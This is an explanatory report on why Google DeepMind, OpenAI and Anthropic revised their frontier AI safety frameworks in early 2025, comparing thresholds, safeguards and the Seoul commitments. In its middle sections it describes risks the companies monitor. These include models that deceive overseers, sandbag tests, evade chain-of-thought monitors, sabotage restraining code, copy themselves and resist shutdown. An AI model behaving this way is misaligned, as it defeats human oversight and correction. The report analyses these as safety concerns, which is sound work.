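# Why Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic revised their safety frameworks between February and May 2025

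## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what is there to explain about early 2025?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model abilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does when a model has one. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such document that September. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by March 2025.

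Of the three early publishers, Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Between 4 February and 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published one new version and Anthropic published two. During the same months, governments met in Paris for a summit on AI, the second Trump administration took its first steps towards deregulation, and competition between developers intensified. Any of these developments, or causes inside the companies, may have contributed to the revisions.

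### One rule, from capability to safeguard

A framework is built from conditional promises that the developer will apply certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "if-then commitments". The rule on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a complete example.

Its "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Assistance is "counterfactual" only if it goes beyond what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so repeating a textbook does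 not count. A second threshold, Critical, covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

Before a release, OpenAI tests the model with automated "scalable evaluations", each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Experts developed the biological tests, which cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include topics such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker may get around the usual refusals. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, can check the automated results.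 The findings go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders. No single score is decisive, because the group also judges the quality of the evidence.

The "then" requires OpenAI to do two things. It must use security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It must also have safeguards against misuse in place before it offers the model to outsiders. These may include training the model to refuse, monitoring what people ask of it, or limiting access to trusted users. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified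 what safeguards would be adequate.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have rules for the same danger, but the details differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses it needs the protections of ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. These protections should withstand persistent attempts at misuse and attempts by non-state attackers to steal the model's weights. If Anthropic cannot show that a model falls well short of the threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it.

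Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls each of its thresholds a Critical Capability Level. The company runs "early warning evaluations" meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold. If a model does reach one, staff must prepare a safety case, which is a structured, reviewable argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. General release must wait until a corporate governance body finds the argument adequate.

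*Common Elements* divides safety frameworks into nine parts: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the document. METR found all nine at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only the plan for updating was common to all twelve companies. Since the three companies had said they would revise their frameworks, the only thing that needs special explanation is why they all did so within a few months.

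### Who writes a framework, and who can change it

The companies write these documents themselves and can rewrite them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive, or someone they name, decides. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for its advice. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set out much the same chain of command. In the 2025 text, OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, whereas Google DeepMind promises only to review its own "periodically".

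Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff can anonymously report suspected breaches. It also keeps a public log of the versions of its policy. According to that log (Anthropic, 2026), in the policy's first year the company finished a round of tests three days past its own three-month limit. It reported the lapse and extended the limit to six months in the next version. Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to set the rule, judge its own compliance or change the rule.

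No law in early 2025 required Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic to have a safety framework. When OpenAI published its April revision, The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that safety evaluations in the United States and Britain were still voluntary and that mandatory risk assessments under the EU's AI Act were yet to come. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the companies had promised to publish frameworks, but that promise was voluntary too. Legal duties came later, and OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet rules in California and the EU. Between February and May 2025, no regulator set the date of a revision or had to approve it. Outside pressure could still have affected the revisions, but only through the companies' own decisions.

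### The versions up to May 2025

Google DeepMind (2024) and OpenAI date their frameworks on the documents themselves; Anthropic's dates are the days on which its versions took effect.

| Date | Company | Version | Time since the company's previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0 | first version |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | first version |
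| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | FSF 1.0 | first version |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 | 13 months |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 2.0 | 8½ months |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 | 5½ months |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 16 months |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 | 6 weeks |

The three companies together revised a framework only once in the more than sixteen months between the first RSP and February 2025, then four times in 99 days. That count overstates how much changed, because Anthropic describes the changes in both of its 2025 versions as minor. The second amended a single footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard covers. The other two were major revisions, one by Google DeepMind and one by OpenAI, ten weeks apart.

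Some bunching was also likely anyway, because a company cannot revise a framework before it has one, and Google DeepMind's was less than nine months old when the cluster began. The intervals in the last column range from six weeks to sixteen months, so the companies were plainly not following a common review cycle.

### Two questions and five explanations

The timing of the companies' revisions and the content of the new texts may have different explanations. A company that has promised to publish something by a certain day may fill the document with changes it had been planning for a year, in which case the promise explains the date but none of the content. Months of experience may also convince a company that its testing rules are wrong without giving it any reason to publish in April rather than in January.

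The reasons companies give in the documents mostly concern the second question, and even there they need careful reading. In the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic says it is updating the policy to take account of the lessons of the last year. The version that took effect six weeks later repeats this sentence word for word. The statement may well be true, but it cannot explain why Anthropic chose either date.

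A shared deadline is the simplest candidate explanation for the timing. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) presented Google DeepMind's revision as coming ahead of that summit. If the deadline was the cause, the revisions should cluster shortly before it, and each one that came afterwards needs a further explanation, such as a company running late.

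Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, was hostile to much of its predecessor's approach to AI, and companies may have wanted to stay on good terms with it. If that explains the revisions, they should follow particular political events, with enough time in between to redraft a document, and the changes should suit the new administration's aims. For instance, a company might drop a subject the administration disliked, or soften a promise that seemed likely to hold back American industry. A change that the company had already announced in 2024, or one that made its obligations stricter, would be weak evidence of political pressure.

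Competition could influence frameworks because safeguards take time and money, and a company that applies them may lose ground to one that does not. If competition drove the revisions, the new texts should contain provisions such as a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax or withhold safeguards depending on what other developers do. Revisions should also follow soon after a rival's release. But a developer could also have a safety reason for including such a clause. In discussing coordination, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that one company's measures do less good if others fail to adopt comparable protections.

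The companies may also have learned the same lessons from using their frameworks. By the spring of 2025, each had used one for most of a year or longer, and all were testing similar models for similar dangers. If shared lessons led to the revisions, the same technical changes should appear at more than one company. There should also be signs that the changes came from practice, either because the company announced them beforehand or because they can be traced to a problem it had when using its framework. For example, Google DeepMind's first framework ended with a list of issues to address in later versions, which can be compared with the changes it then made. Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, because companies read one another's documents and can copy them.

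Finally, the revisions may have had no common cause. Each company launches models on its own schedule, and a new model may require the company to decide something about a threshold or safeguard that its existing framework does not settle. If this explains the cluster, each revision should fall close to a launch by the same company and have no particular connection to what the other two were doing. With three companies and four dates, chance could easily produce a cluster of this size.

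Several of these explanations can be true at once. They can differ between companies, and one can explain a document's date while another explains its content. Some evidence also fits more than one explanation. For example, Google DeepMind published its revision the week before the Paris summit, which fits the summit being a deadline, but the company had already written in May 2024 that it aimed to have its first framework implemented by early 2025.

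## What did the three companies change, and what reasons did they give?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI rewrote most of their frameworks in early 2025, while Anthropic changed only a few passages in its March version. Each company made some rules stricter and dropped or softened at least one earlier promise. Anthropic gave reasons for both what it added and what it dropped. Google DeepMind and OpenAI explained most of their additions but left several relaxations unexplained.

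### Google DeepMind's version 2.0

*Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the blog post that announced version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, lists protection against the theft of model weights first among the changes. In version 1.0, the company had described five security levels of its own, from ordinary corporate controls at Level 0 to specialised hardware and software at Level 4 that keep the weights out of reach of almost everybody, including staff. It had not said which level each capability threshold called for, and left that for later versions. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced its own levels with those of RAND, an American research institute, and recommended one for each threshold that concerns misuse.

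RAND's scale has five security levels, which differ in the kind of attacker they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professionals looking for an easy target, and Level 3 criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are for attacks by the most capable states, with Level 5 reserved for their top-priority operations.

| Google DeepMind's threshold | What the model can do | Recommended RAND level |
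|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Greatly increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | 2 |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of attacks on weakly defended organisations | 2 |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more | 2 |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Substantially speed up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | 3 |
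| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind's recommendations reflect how much harm a stolen model could do, who might steal it, and the drawbacks of the security. The company says that a leak of a model at the weapons threshold could be "highly damaging", but it recommends Level 2 because low-resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal one. For cyberattacks, it argues that defenders may also benefit from such models, so the net harm of a theft is uncertain and does not justify security that would slow innovation. It recommends the strictest security for models that automate AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to build far more capable models.

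The argument about weapons has a gap, since a well-equipped group could steal the weights and pass them on to people who could never have stolen them. Google DeepMind later raised its standard for misuse risks to a "Level 2+" that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk's newsletter article on a later version of the framework.

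It is hard to tell whether the security levels recommended in February were stricter than those in version 1.0. In version 1.0, the lowest level above ordinary practice corresponded roughly to RAND Level 3, which is higher than the February recommendation for weapons and cyberattacks. But Google DeepMind had never assigned that level to the weapons and cyberattack thresholds, and it had taken the comparison with RAND's levels from an earlier RAND working paper. The new levels are also advice to the whole industry. Google DeepMind says that it may adjust them if, for instance, similar models are already widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe harm, and that its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

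Version 2.0 also has a single procedure for any model that reaches a misuse threshold. A governance body reviews the safety case before general release, and staff keep it up to date afterwards. Version 1.0 had four deployment levels, ranging from ordinary filters and safety training to near-certainty that nobody could access the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind called reaching the highest level an open research problem. The third level already included safety cases. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote to version 2.0 that it based the new procedure on the third level because the process also suits more serious risks and is "worth applying to all" the thresholds.

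The extension makes the framework stricter, but Google DeepMind left out two details of the old level. Staff were supposed to keep the number of incidents below a limit fixed in advance, and to show before deployment that the safeguards met it. Under the new text, the governance body decides whether an argument is adequate, and no number is required. The review is also compulsory only before "general availability", which the company defines as public release for production use without significant restrictions, so it can release to a limited group of customers before the review.

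Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive alignment, which covers the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Version 1.0 dealt with people misusing models and mentioned misaligned AI only as a possible later addition. The new section sets two thresholds for what the company calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the lower one if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further protections, the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness means that the model can work out and use details of its environment, and stealth means that it can get around basic oversight. The remedy is an automated monitor that checks the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. A model reaches the upper threshold when monitoring is no longer enough, and the company offers no remedy for this beyond further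 research.

Google DeepMind expects developers to argue that such a model is safe by showing either that it lacks the ability to undermine control or that the monitor would catch it if it tried. The second argument requires a "control evaluation", in which a red team (people who try to defeat the protections) tests the monitor. However, most of this section consists of recommendations rather than commitments. The company calls the section exploratory, takes no position on how likely deceptive alignment is, and says that monitoring "may" be applied.

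At the same time, Google DeepMind removed Autonomy as a separate risk domain. In version 1.0, a model reached the Autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind says that the new section on misalignment covers most of this risk. It also says that its threat models (accounts of how harm could come about) for people misusing such a model indicate no need for extra deployment safeguards, and that RAND Level 2 security would be enough. The new thresholds only partly replace the old one because they measure different abilities. A model might be able to rent servers and copy itself without being stealthy enough to evade a monitor.

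Google DeepMind changed several other thresholds. The old biosecurity domain now includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Google DeepMind had named in 2024 as candidates for inclusion. Version 1.0 had two biological thresholds, one for a model that helps amateurs develop known threats and one for a model that helps experts develop new ones. The new version has only a threshold for helping low-resourced actors, and Google DeepMind does not explain why it removed the one for experts. The threshold for full automation of AI research became stricter. Under the old wording, a model had to do the work at a fraction of human labour costs, but it now reaches the threshold once it is competitive with the cost of human researchers who use AI tools.

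### The softer wording on testing and pauses

The new text is less specific about how often Google DeepMind tests its models. In version 1.0, the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Effective compute combines a model's size, training data, computing power and algorithmic improvements into one measure. The company estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model roughly two to two and a half times as large. It also planned to set its alarms early enough that a model would trigger one while still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a threshold.

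In version 2.0, Google DeepMind intends to test its most powerful models "regularly". It still plans tests that give a warning if a model might reach a threshold before the next round. It now also intends to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. But outsiders can no longer compare its testing with a stated interval. The loss is limited because the old intervals were only an aim, and the company could have missed them without breaking a promise.

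Google DeepMind made a similar change to its policy for when a model triggers an alarm before the safeguards are ready. In 2024, it wrote that it "would" put further deployment or development on hold or take additional steps, such as more precise tests. Either way, it had to ensure that no model reached a threshold without appropriate security or went into use without appropriate safeguards. Under version 2.0, the company draws up a response plan, which "may involve" a hold until it can apply adequate protections. The old wording did not require a pause in every case, but it committed the company to having protections in place, while the new wording commits it to writing a plan.

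Version 2.0 partly compensates for this by naming three internal councils that may review the plan, whereas version 1.0 named none. Google DeepMind also aims to inform governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. In 2024 it had said only that it was exploring how to alert outside bodies.

Google DeepMind attributes the revision to its work with experts in industry, universities and government, and to its use of the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0. In the announcement, it also justifies particular changes by saying that every critical capability deserves the full safety-case procedure, that the spread of models able to automate AI research could outpace society's ability to adapt, and that the field should prepare for deceptive alignment even though nobody knows how likely it is. It does not say which problem in testing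 Gemini 2.0 led to which change. Neither the announcement nor the framework explains the looser wording on testing intervals and pauses.

### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI is more explicit about its reasons. In a section on why it is updating the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists four ways in which its circumstances are changing:

- **Stronger models.** Until then, OpenAI had considered its models safe to release mainly because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm. It expected that to change soon, so it needed safeguards that it could rely on, and more planning across the company.
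- **More frequent releases.** Advances in reasoning had made it possible to improve models without as much new training. Tests had to keep up with the faster pace.
- **More developers.** As the number of companies with frontier models grew, OpenAI thought it more important to share its latest thinking and contribute to common safety work.
- **More experience.** A year of work on safety frameworks, at OpenAI and elsewhere, had made it clearer which risks to give priority and how to handle them.

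The first three reasons describe conditions in early 2025, so they could help explain why OpenAI revised its framework that year rather than earlier. None of them explains why the revision came in April.

Experience is OpenAI's reason for changing how it chooses risks. In the first version, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, and it kept looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. In version 2, OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

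- It is **plausible**: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It is **measurable**: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- It is **severe**: the harm would reach the scale that the framework defines.
- It is **net new**: people could not already cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- It is **instantaneous or irremediable**: the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it has begun.

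Three Tracked Categories pass this test: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which used to be part of model autonomy. Persuasion left the framework altogether. OpenAI placed five other capabilities in new Research Categories, for which it promises to work on threat models and tests but sets no thresholds:

- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
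- **Sandbagging** means performing differently in tests than in real use, which makes the tests unreliable.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** covers a model that can survive, copy itself and resist being shut down.
- **Undermining safeguards** includes deceiving overseers and sabotaging the code that is supposed to restrain the model.
- **Nuclear and radiological** capabilities are those that could help someone make such weapons.

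Some Research Categories can still affect a release. For example, if a model has reached a High or Critical threshold in a Tracked Category and OpenAI finds that it also tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI must account for that tendency when arguing that the model is safe.

OpenAI says it moved nuclear risk because nobody can study the danger fully outside a classified setting. It notes that basic facts about weapon design are public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and secret, and a builder would also need fissile material and special equipment. OpenAI continues to train its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons and says it will consult US national security officials. For long-range autonomy and replication, its reason is that the threat models are not yet mature enough.

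The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts the decision on nuclear risk but rejects the one on autonomy, because he thinks models are quickly becoming more autonomous. He also objects to the criteria themselves, because he thinks a developer that protects only against dangers it can describe in advance will miss those it has not thought of. OpenAI had also dropped its category for unknown dangers. OpenAI's position has some merit, since a threshold that nobody can measure cannot reliably trigger safeguards. But that is a reason to develop better tests, and it leaves open what OpenAI should do in the meantime. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, raised a related worry, telling Fortune that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks less priority just as their models came closer to them (Goldman and Kahn,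 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

### From a risk score to a report on safeguards

The first version of OpenAI's framework graded each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The revised version keeps only High and Critical, and OpenAI explains that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is surprising, because under the first version OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score, measured with safeguards in place, was Medium or lower.

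Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI used to refuse to release any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions. thezvi describes the new text as a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments but concludes that it makes no practical difference on this point. His conclusion fits the wording better than Goldman and Kahn's account, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards were added. OpenAI could therefore already release a highly capable model if safeguards lowered its risk score enough.

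The more important change is in how OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It used to run the same tests on the model with and without them and compare the scores. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed". One likely problem is that a model with safeguards may refuse every question in a test and still give dangerous help to someone who finds a way around its refusals.

OpenAI replaced it with Safeguards Reports. Staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, match each one with safeguards, record how well the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. For misuse, they can argue that the model reliably refuses to help, that monitoring would catch offenders in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To support the claim about refusals, they might count how often red teams get past the refusals with a given amount of effort.

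OpenAI also asks for evidence that a model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. A model at the High cybersecurity threshold needs protections against such harm before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an ailabwatch newsletter article comparing the two versions, calls this attention to internal use "much better" than the single sentence on alignment in the old text. The article also finds the connection between tests and safeguards clearer. Its main complaint is that OpenAI does not say how certain it must be that a safeguard works, which leaves the framework without much of a commitment. A Safeguards Report should give the Safety Advisory Group more information than a second test score did, but the old score had a set limit, and the group must now judge for itself whether the remaining risk is small enough.

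OpenAI also raised the bar for halting development. In the first version, a model's autonomy was Critical if it could do AI research entirely by itself, such as by finding a way to double the efficiency of computing power. A model also reached that level if it could steal its own weights, or survive and copy itself in the outside world. For a self-improving model, version 2 requires either a "superhuman" research agent or a much faster pace of progress. OpenAI defines that pace as a full generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. thezvi calculates that the company would get through at least three generations before noticing it had crossed this line. The pace test is only a fallback in case the other test fails, but a superhuman research agent is also a higher bar than the old definition.

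### What OpenAI changed in its testing

OpenAI relies more on automated "scalable evaluations" than before, and it links them to its faster releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement, says that OpenAI has built a growing set of these tests. The announcement does not mention that OpenAI dropped the fixed interval in the first version, which called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Under version 2, OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment, but it tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk.

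OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside checks. It had promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or on request from the company's leaders or board. It now works with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such help is available and feasible. The framework's appendix has a change log of twelve entries, including one on giving less priority to safety drills, the emergency rehearsals that the first version had recommended at least once a year. The log omits the abandoned testing interval and the weaker promise on audits, and thezvi warns readers not to rely on it because it is incomplete.

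OpenAI drew public criticism for omitting from version 2 its earlier general commitment to test fine-tuned models. An attacker who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove its refusals and make it better at a harmful task. In the first version, OpenAI therefore committed to testing models it had fine-tuned for a particular misuse, with no safeguards in place, to see the "worst known case". In version 2, OpenAI tests a model that hardly ever refuses, with the best settings and software. It says that such measures should depend on how much access an attacker is likely to have, and gives "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" as an example. Fine-tuning is no longer a general requirement for models that stay on OpenAI's own servers.

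Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn quote his comment that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, since this had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required. The change log supports his complaint that OpenAI made the change quietly. In the closest entry, which does not mention fine-tuning, OpenAI says it will consider a range of techniques to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

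One argument for OpenAI's approach is that someone who can use a model only through a chat window cannot retrain it, so a test on a retrained version may exaggerate what that person could do. OpenAI says that later letting customers fine-tune the model, or releasing its weights, can count as a new deployment and require a new assessment. It also treats every test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it.

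But a thief who copies the weights can fine-tune the model even if OpenAI lets no customer do so. The framework requires stricter security against theft for models that reach the High threshold, yet OpenAI judges whether a model has reached it using tests that may not include fine-tuning. A model could therefore test below the threshold and get weaker protection against theft than its full abilities would justify.

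A footnote in the new text also says that models fine-tuned from one that fell below the High threshold will not ordinarily need additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. So Adler's description of the text is broadly right, although OpenAI can still test fine-tuned versions whenever it wants. OpenAI gives no specific reason for narrowing the requirement.

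### Anthropic's version 2.1

Anthropic had done most of its rewriting in October 2024. In version 2.0, according to the policy's changelog, it replaced many detailed rules with general standards and introduced reports on capabilities and on safeguards. The March 2025 version is mainly about what should happen above ASL-3. Version 2.2, released in May, changed only one footnote.

The new threshold, CBRN-4, covers a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic currently takes this to mean that a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could, with the model's help, come close to the abilities of a world-class state bioweapons team. The previous threshold, CBRN-3, covers help to people with a basic technical education. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require its ASL-4 standards, but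 had not yet written them and promised details in a future update.

Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research and development in two. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It then needs ASL-3 security, and Anthropic must set out the main risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and show how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if it dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute. It then needs at least ASL-4 security, which should protect its weights from theft by states.

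Anthropic bases its definition of the AI R&D-5 threshold on an estimate of past progress. It assumes that from 2018 to 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 a year, and improvements made after training added a factor of about 3, which is an informal guess. Together these multiply to about 35 a year. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or projects two years of such growth in a single year, which is roughly a thousandfold increase.

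According to the changelog, the split was meant to separate two levels and add detail about their safeguards. It is unclear from the changelog whether AI R&D-4 now has lighter requirements than the combined threshold did.

Anthropic also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, the tests for ASL-4 would have been due with its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic now says that this would add needless complexity because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it will reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moves to a new set of safeguards. The objection is reasonable, since a model may be much more advanced in AI research than in weapons design. But the change also allows Anthropic to introduce a model that needs ASL-3 protections without first defining the tests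 for ASL-4.

### Which changes were stricter?

A change is tighter if the company must do more to comply with the new text than with the old one, and looser if it can do less. The direction is unclear if the two versions measure different things, or if the effect depends entirely on how staff use their judgement.

| Company | Tighter | Looser | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Safety case for every misuse threshold; thresholds for deceptive alignment; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons added | Testing "regularly" instead of at stated intervals; a hold that a plan "may involve"; no target for incidents; no threshold for experts developing new biological threats; adoption may depend on other developers | RAND levels in place of its own; Autonomy replaced by deceptive alignment |
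| OpenAI | Safeguards Reports; protections against misaligned models in some internal use; work on sandbagging and on models that undermine safeguards | No test at each doubling of effective compute; less testing of fine-tuned versions; outside audits no longer promised; nuclear risk and replication without thresholds; persuasion removed; higher bar for Critical self-improvement; a competitor clause | Two levels in place of four; five criteria for tracked risks; judgement of safeguards in place of a second score |
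| Anthropic | New threshold for state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | AI R&D threshold split in two |

The entries in the table differ greatly in importance, so counting them would be misleading. The safety-case rule applies to all of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, whereas OpenAI's safety drills or Google DeepMind's target for incidents may have mattered little in practice. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added rules for dangers that their first versions had barely covered, but in the same documents they removed figures and promises that outsiders could have used to check the companies. The early-2025 revisions as a group were therefore neither a general retreat nor a general strengthening.

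All three companies now have two thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. Each uses past progress as a benchmark, but they set the thresholds at very different levels. A doubling of the usual pace is enough for Google DeepMind's lower threshold, while Anthropic uses a doubling for its higher one. OpenAI's measure for its higher threshold, Critical, is progress at five times the 2024 speed. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measures effective compute, OpenAI measures the time between model generations, and Google DeepMind does not say how it would measure progress.

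All three companies also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as a separate trigger for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind did so in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. Anthropic had done so in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that prompts further tests. Anthropic explained that this ability, at the level it had first considered, would not require ASL-3 protections.

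The three companies moved from fixed rules towards judgement, but at different times and to different degrees. Google DeepMind and OpenAI dropped their numerical testing intervals in early 2025. The March version of Anthropic's framework still requires a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic said the three-month limit it dropped in October 2024 had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

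All three companies attribute their revisions to what they had learned in the previous year, but none explains the timing. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both mention the Seoul commitments in connection with their frameworks, but neither says the commitments determined when it published a new version.

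## Did the Seoul pledge and the Paris summit set the dates?

The Seoul commitments were due by the Paris AI Action Summit of 10–11 February 2025, and several companies published their first safety frameworks around that time. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already had frameworks when they signed. The deadline is therefore a good explanation for the timing of other companies' first frameworks, but a much weaker one for the timing of these three companies' revisions.

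### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies promised to develop their most capable models responsibly, and to show how they had done so by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" in time for the next summit, in France. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

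The Seoul pledge has eight numbered commitments. The first five cover risk management. A company promises to assess its models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It also describes how it will select safeguards and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, and it keeps investing in better methods for each of these steps. In the last three, it promises to assign staff and resources to the work, to be open about how it is keeping its promises, and to explain what part outsiders play in judging its models and its framework.

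The fourth commitment is the most demanding. "In the extreme", a company will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. But the company chooses the threshold, and may define it by the model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. The signatories may also change their approaches as the science develops, provided they tell the public what changed and why. The text contains no penalty for missing the deadline and does not name anyone to judge whether a framework is good enough.

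### Who met the deadline

METR noted in August 2024 that only three of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had released detailed policies before they signed. Four more companies signed later. The UK government added new signatories to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The table combines the original list of signatories with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, and METR's March 2025 count.

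| Position in March 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | |
| Had since published a first framework | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) | |
| Had a framework (order of signing and publishing unclear) | | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Had published only a related document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Had published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

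The file names of three of the new frameworks, in the copies that METR links to, point to February 2025. Cohere's file name includes the month. Amazon's contains what look like two dates, 7 February and 9 February, the latter being the day before the summit began. The file name of xAI's draft has the date 20 February, nine days after the summit ended, although xAI may have released an earlier copy. NVIDIA had no framework when METR compiled its running list, but had one by the March count.

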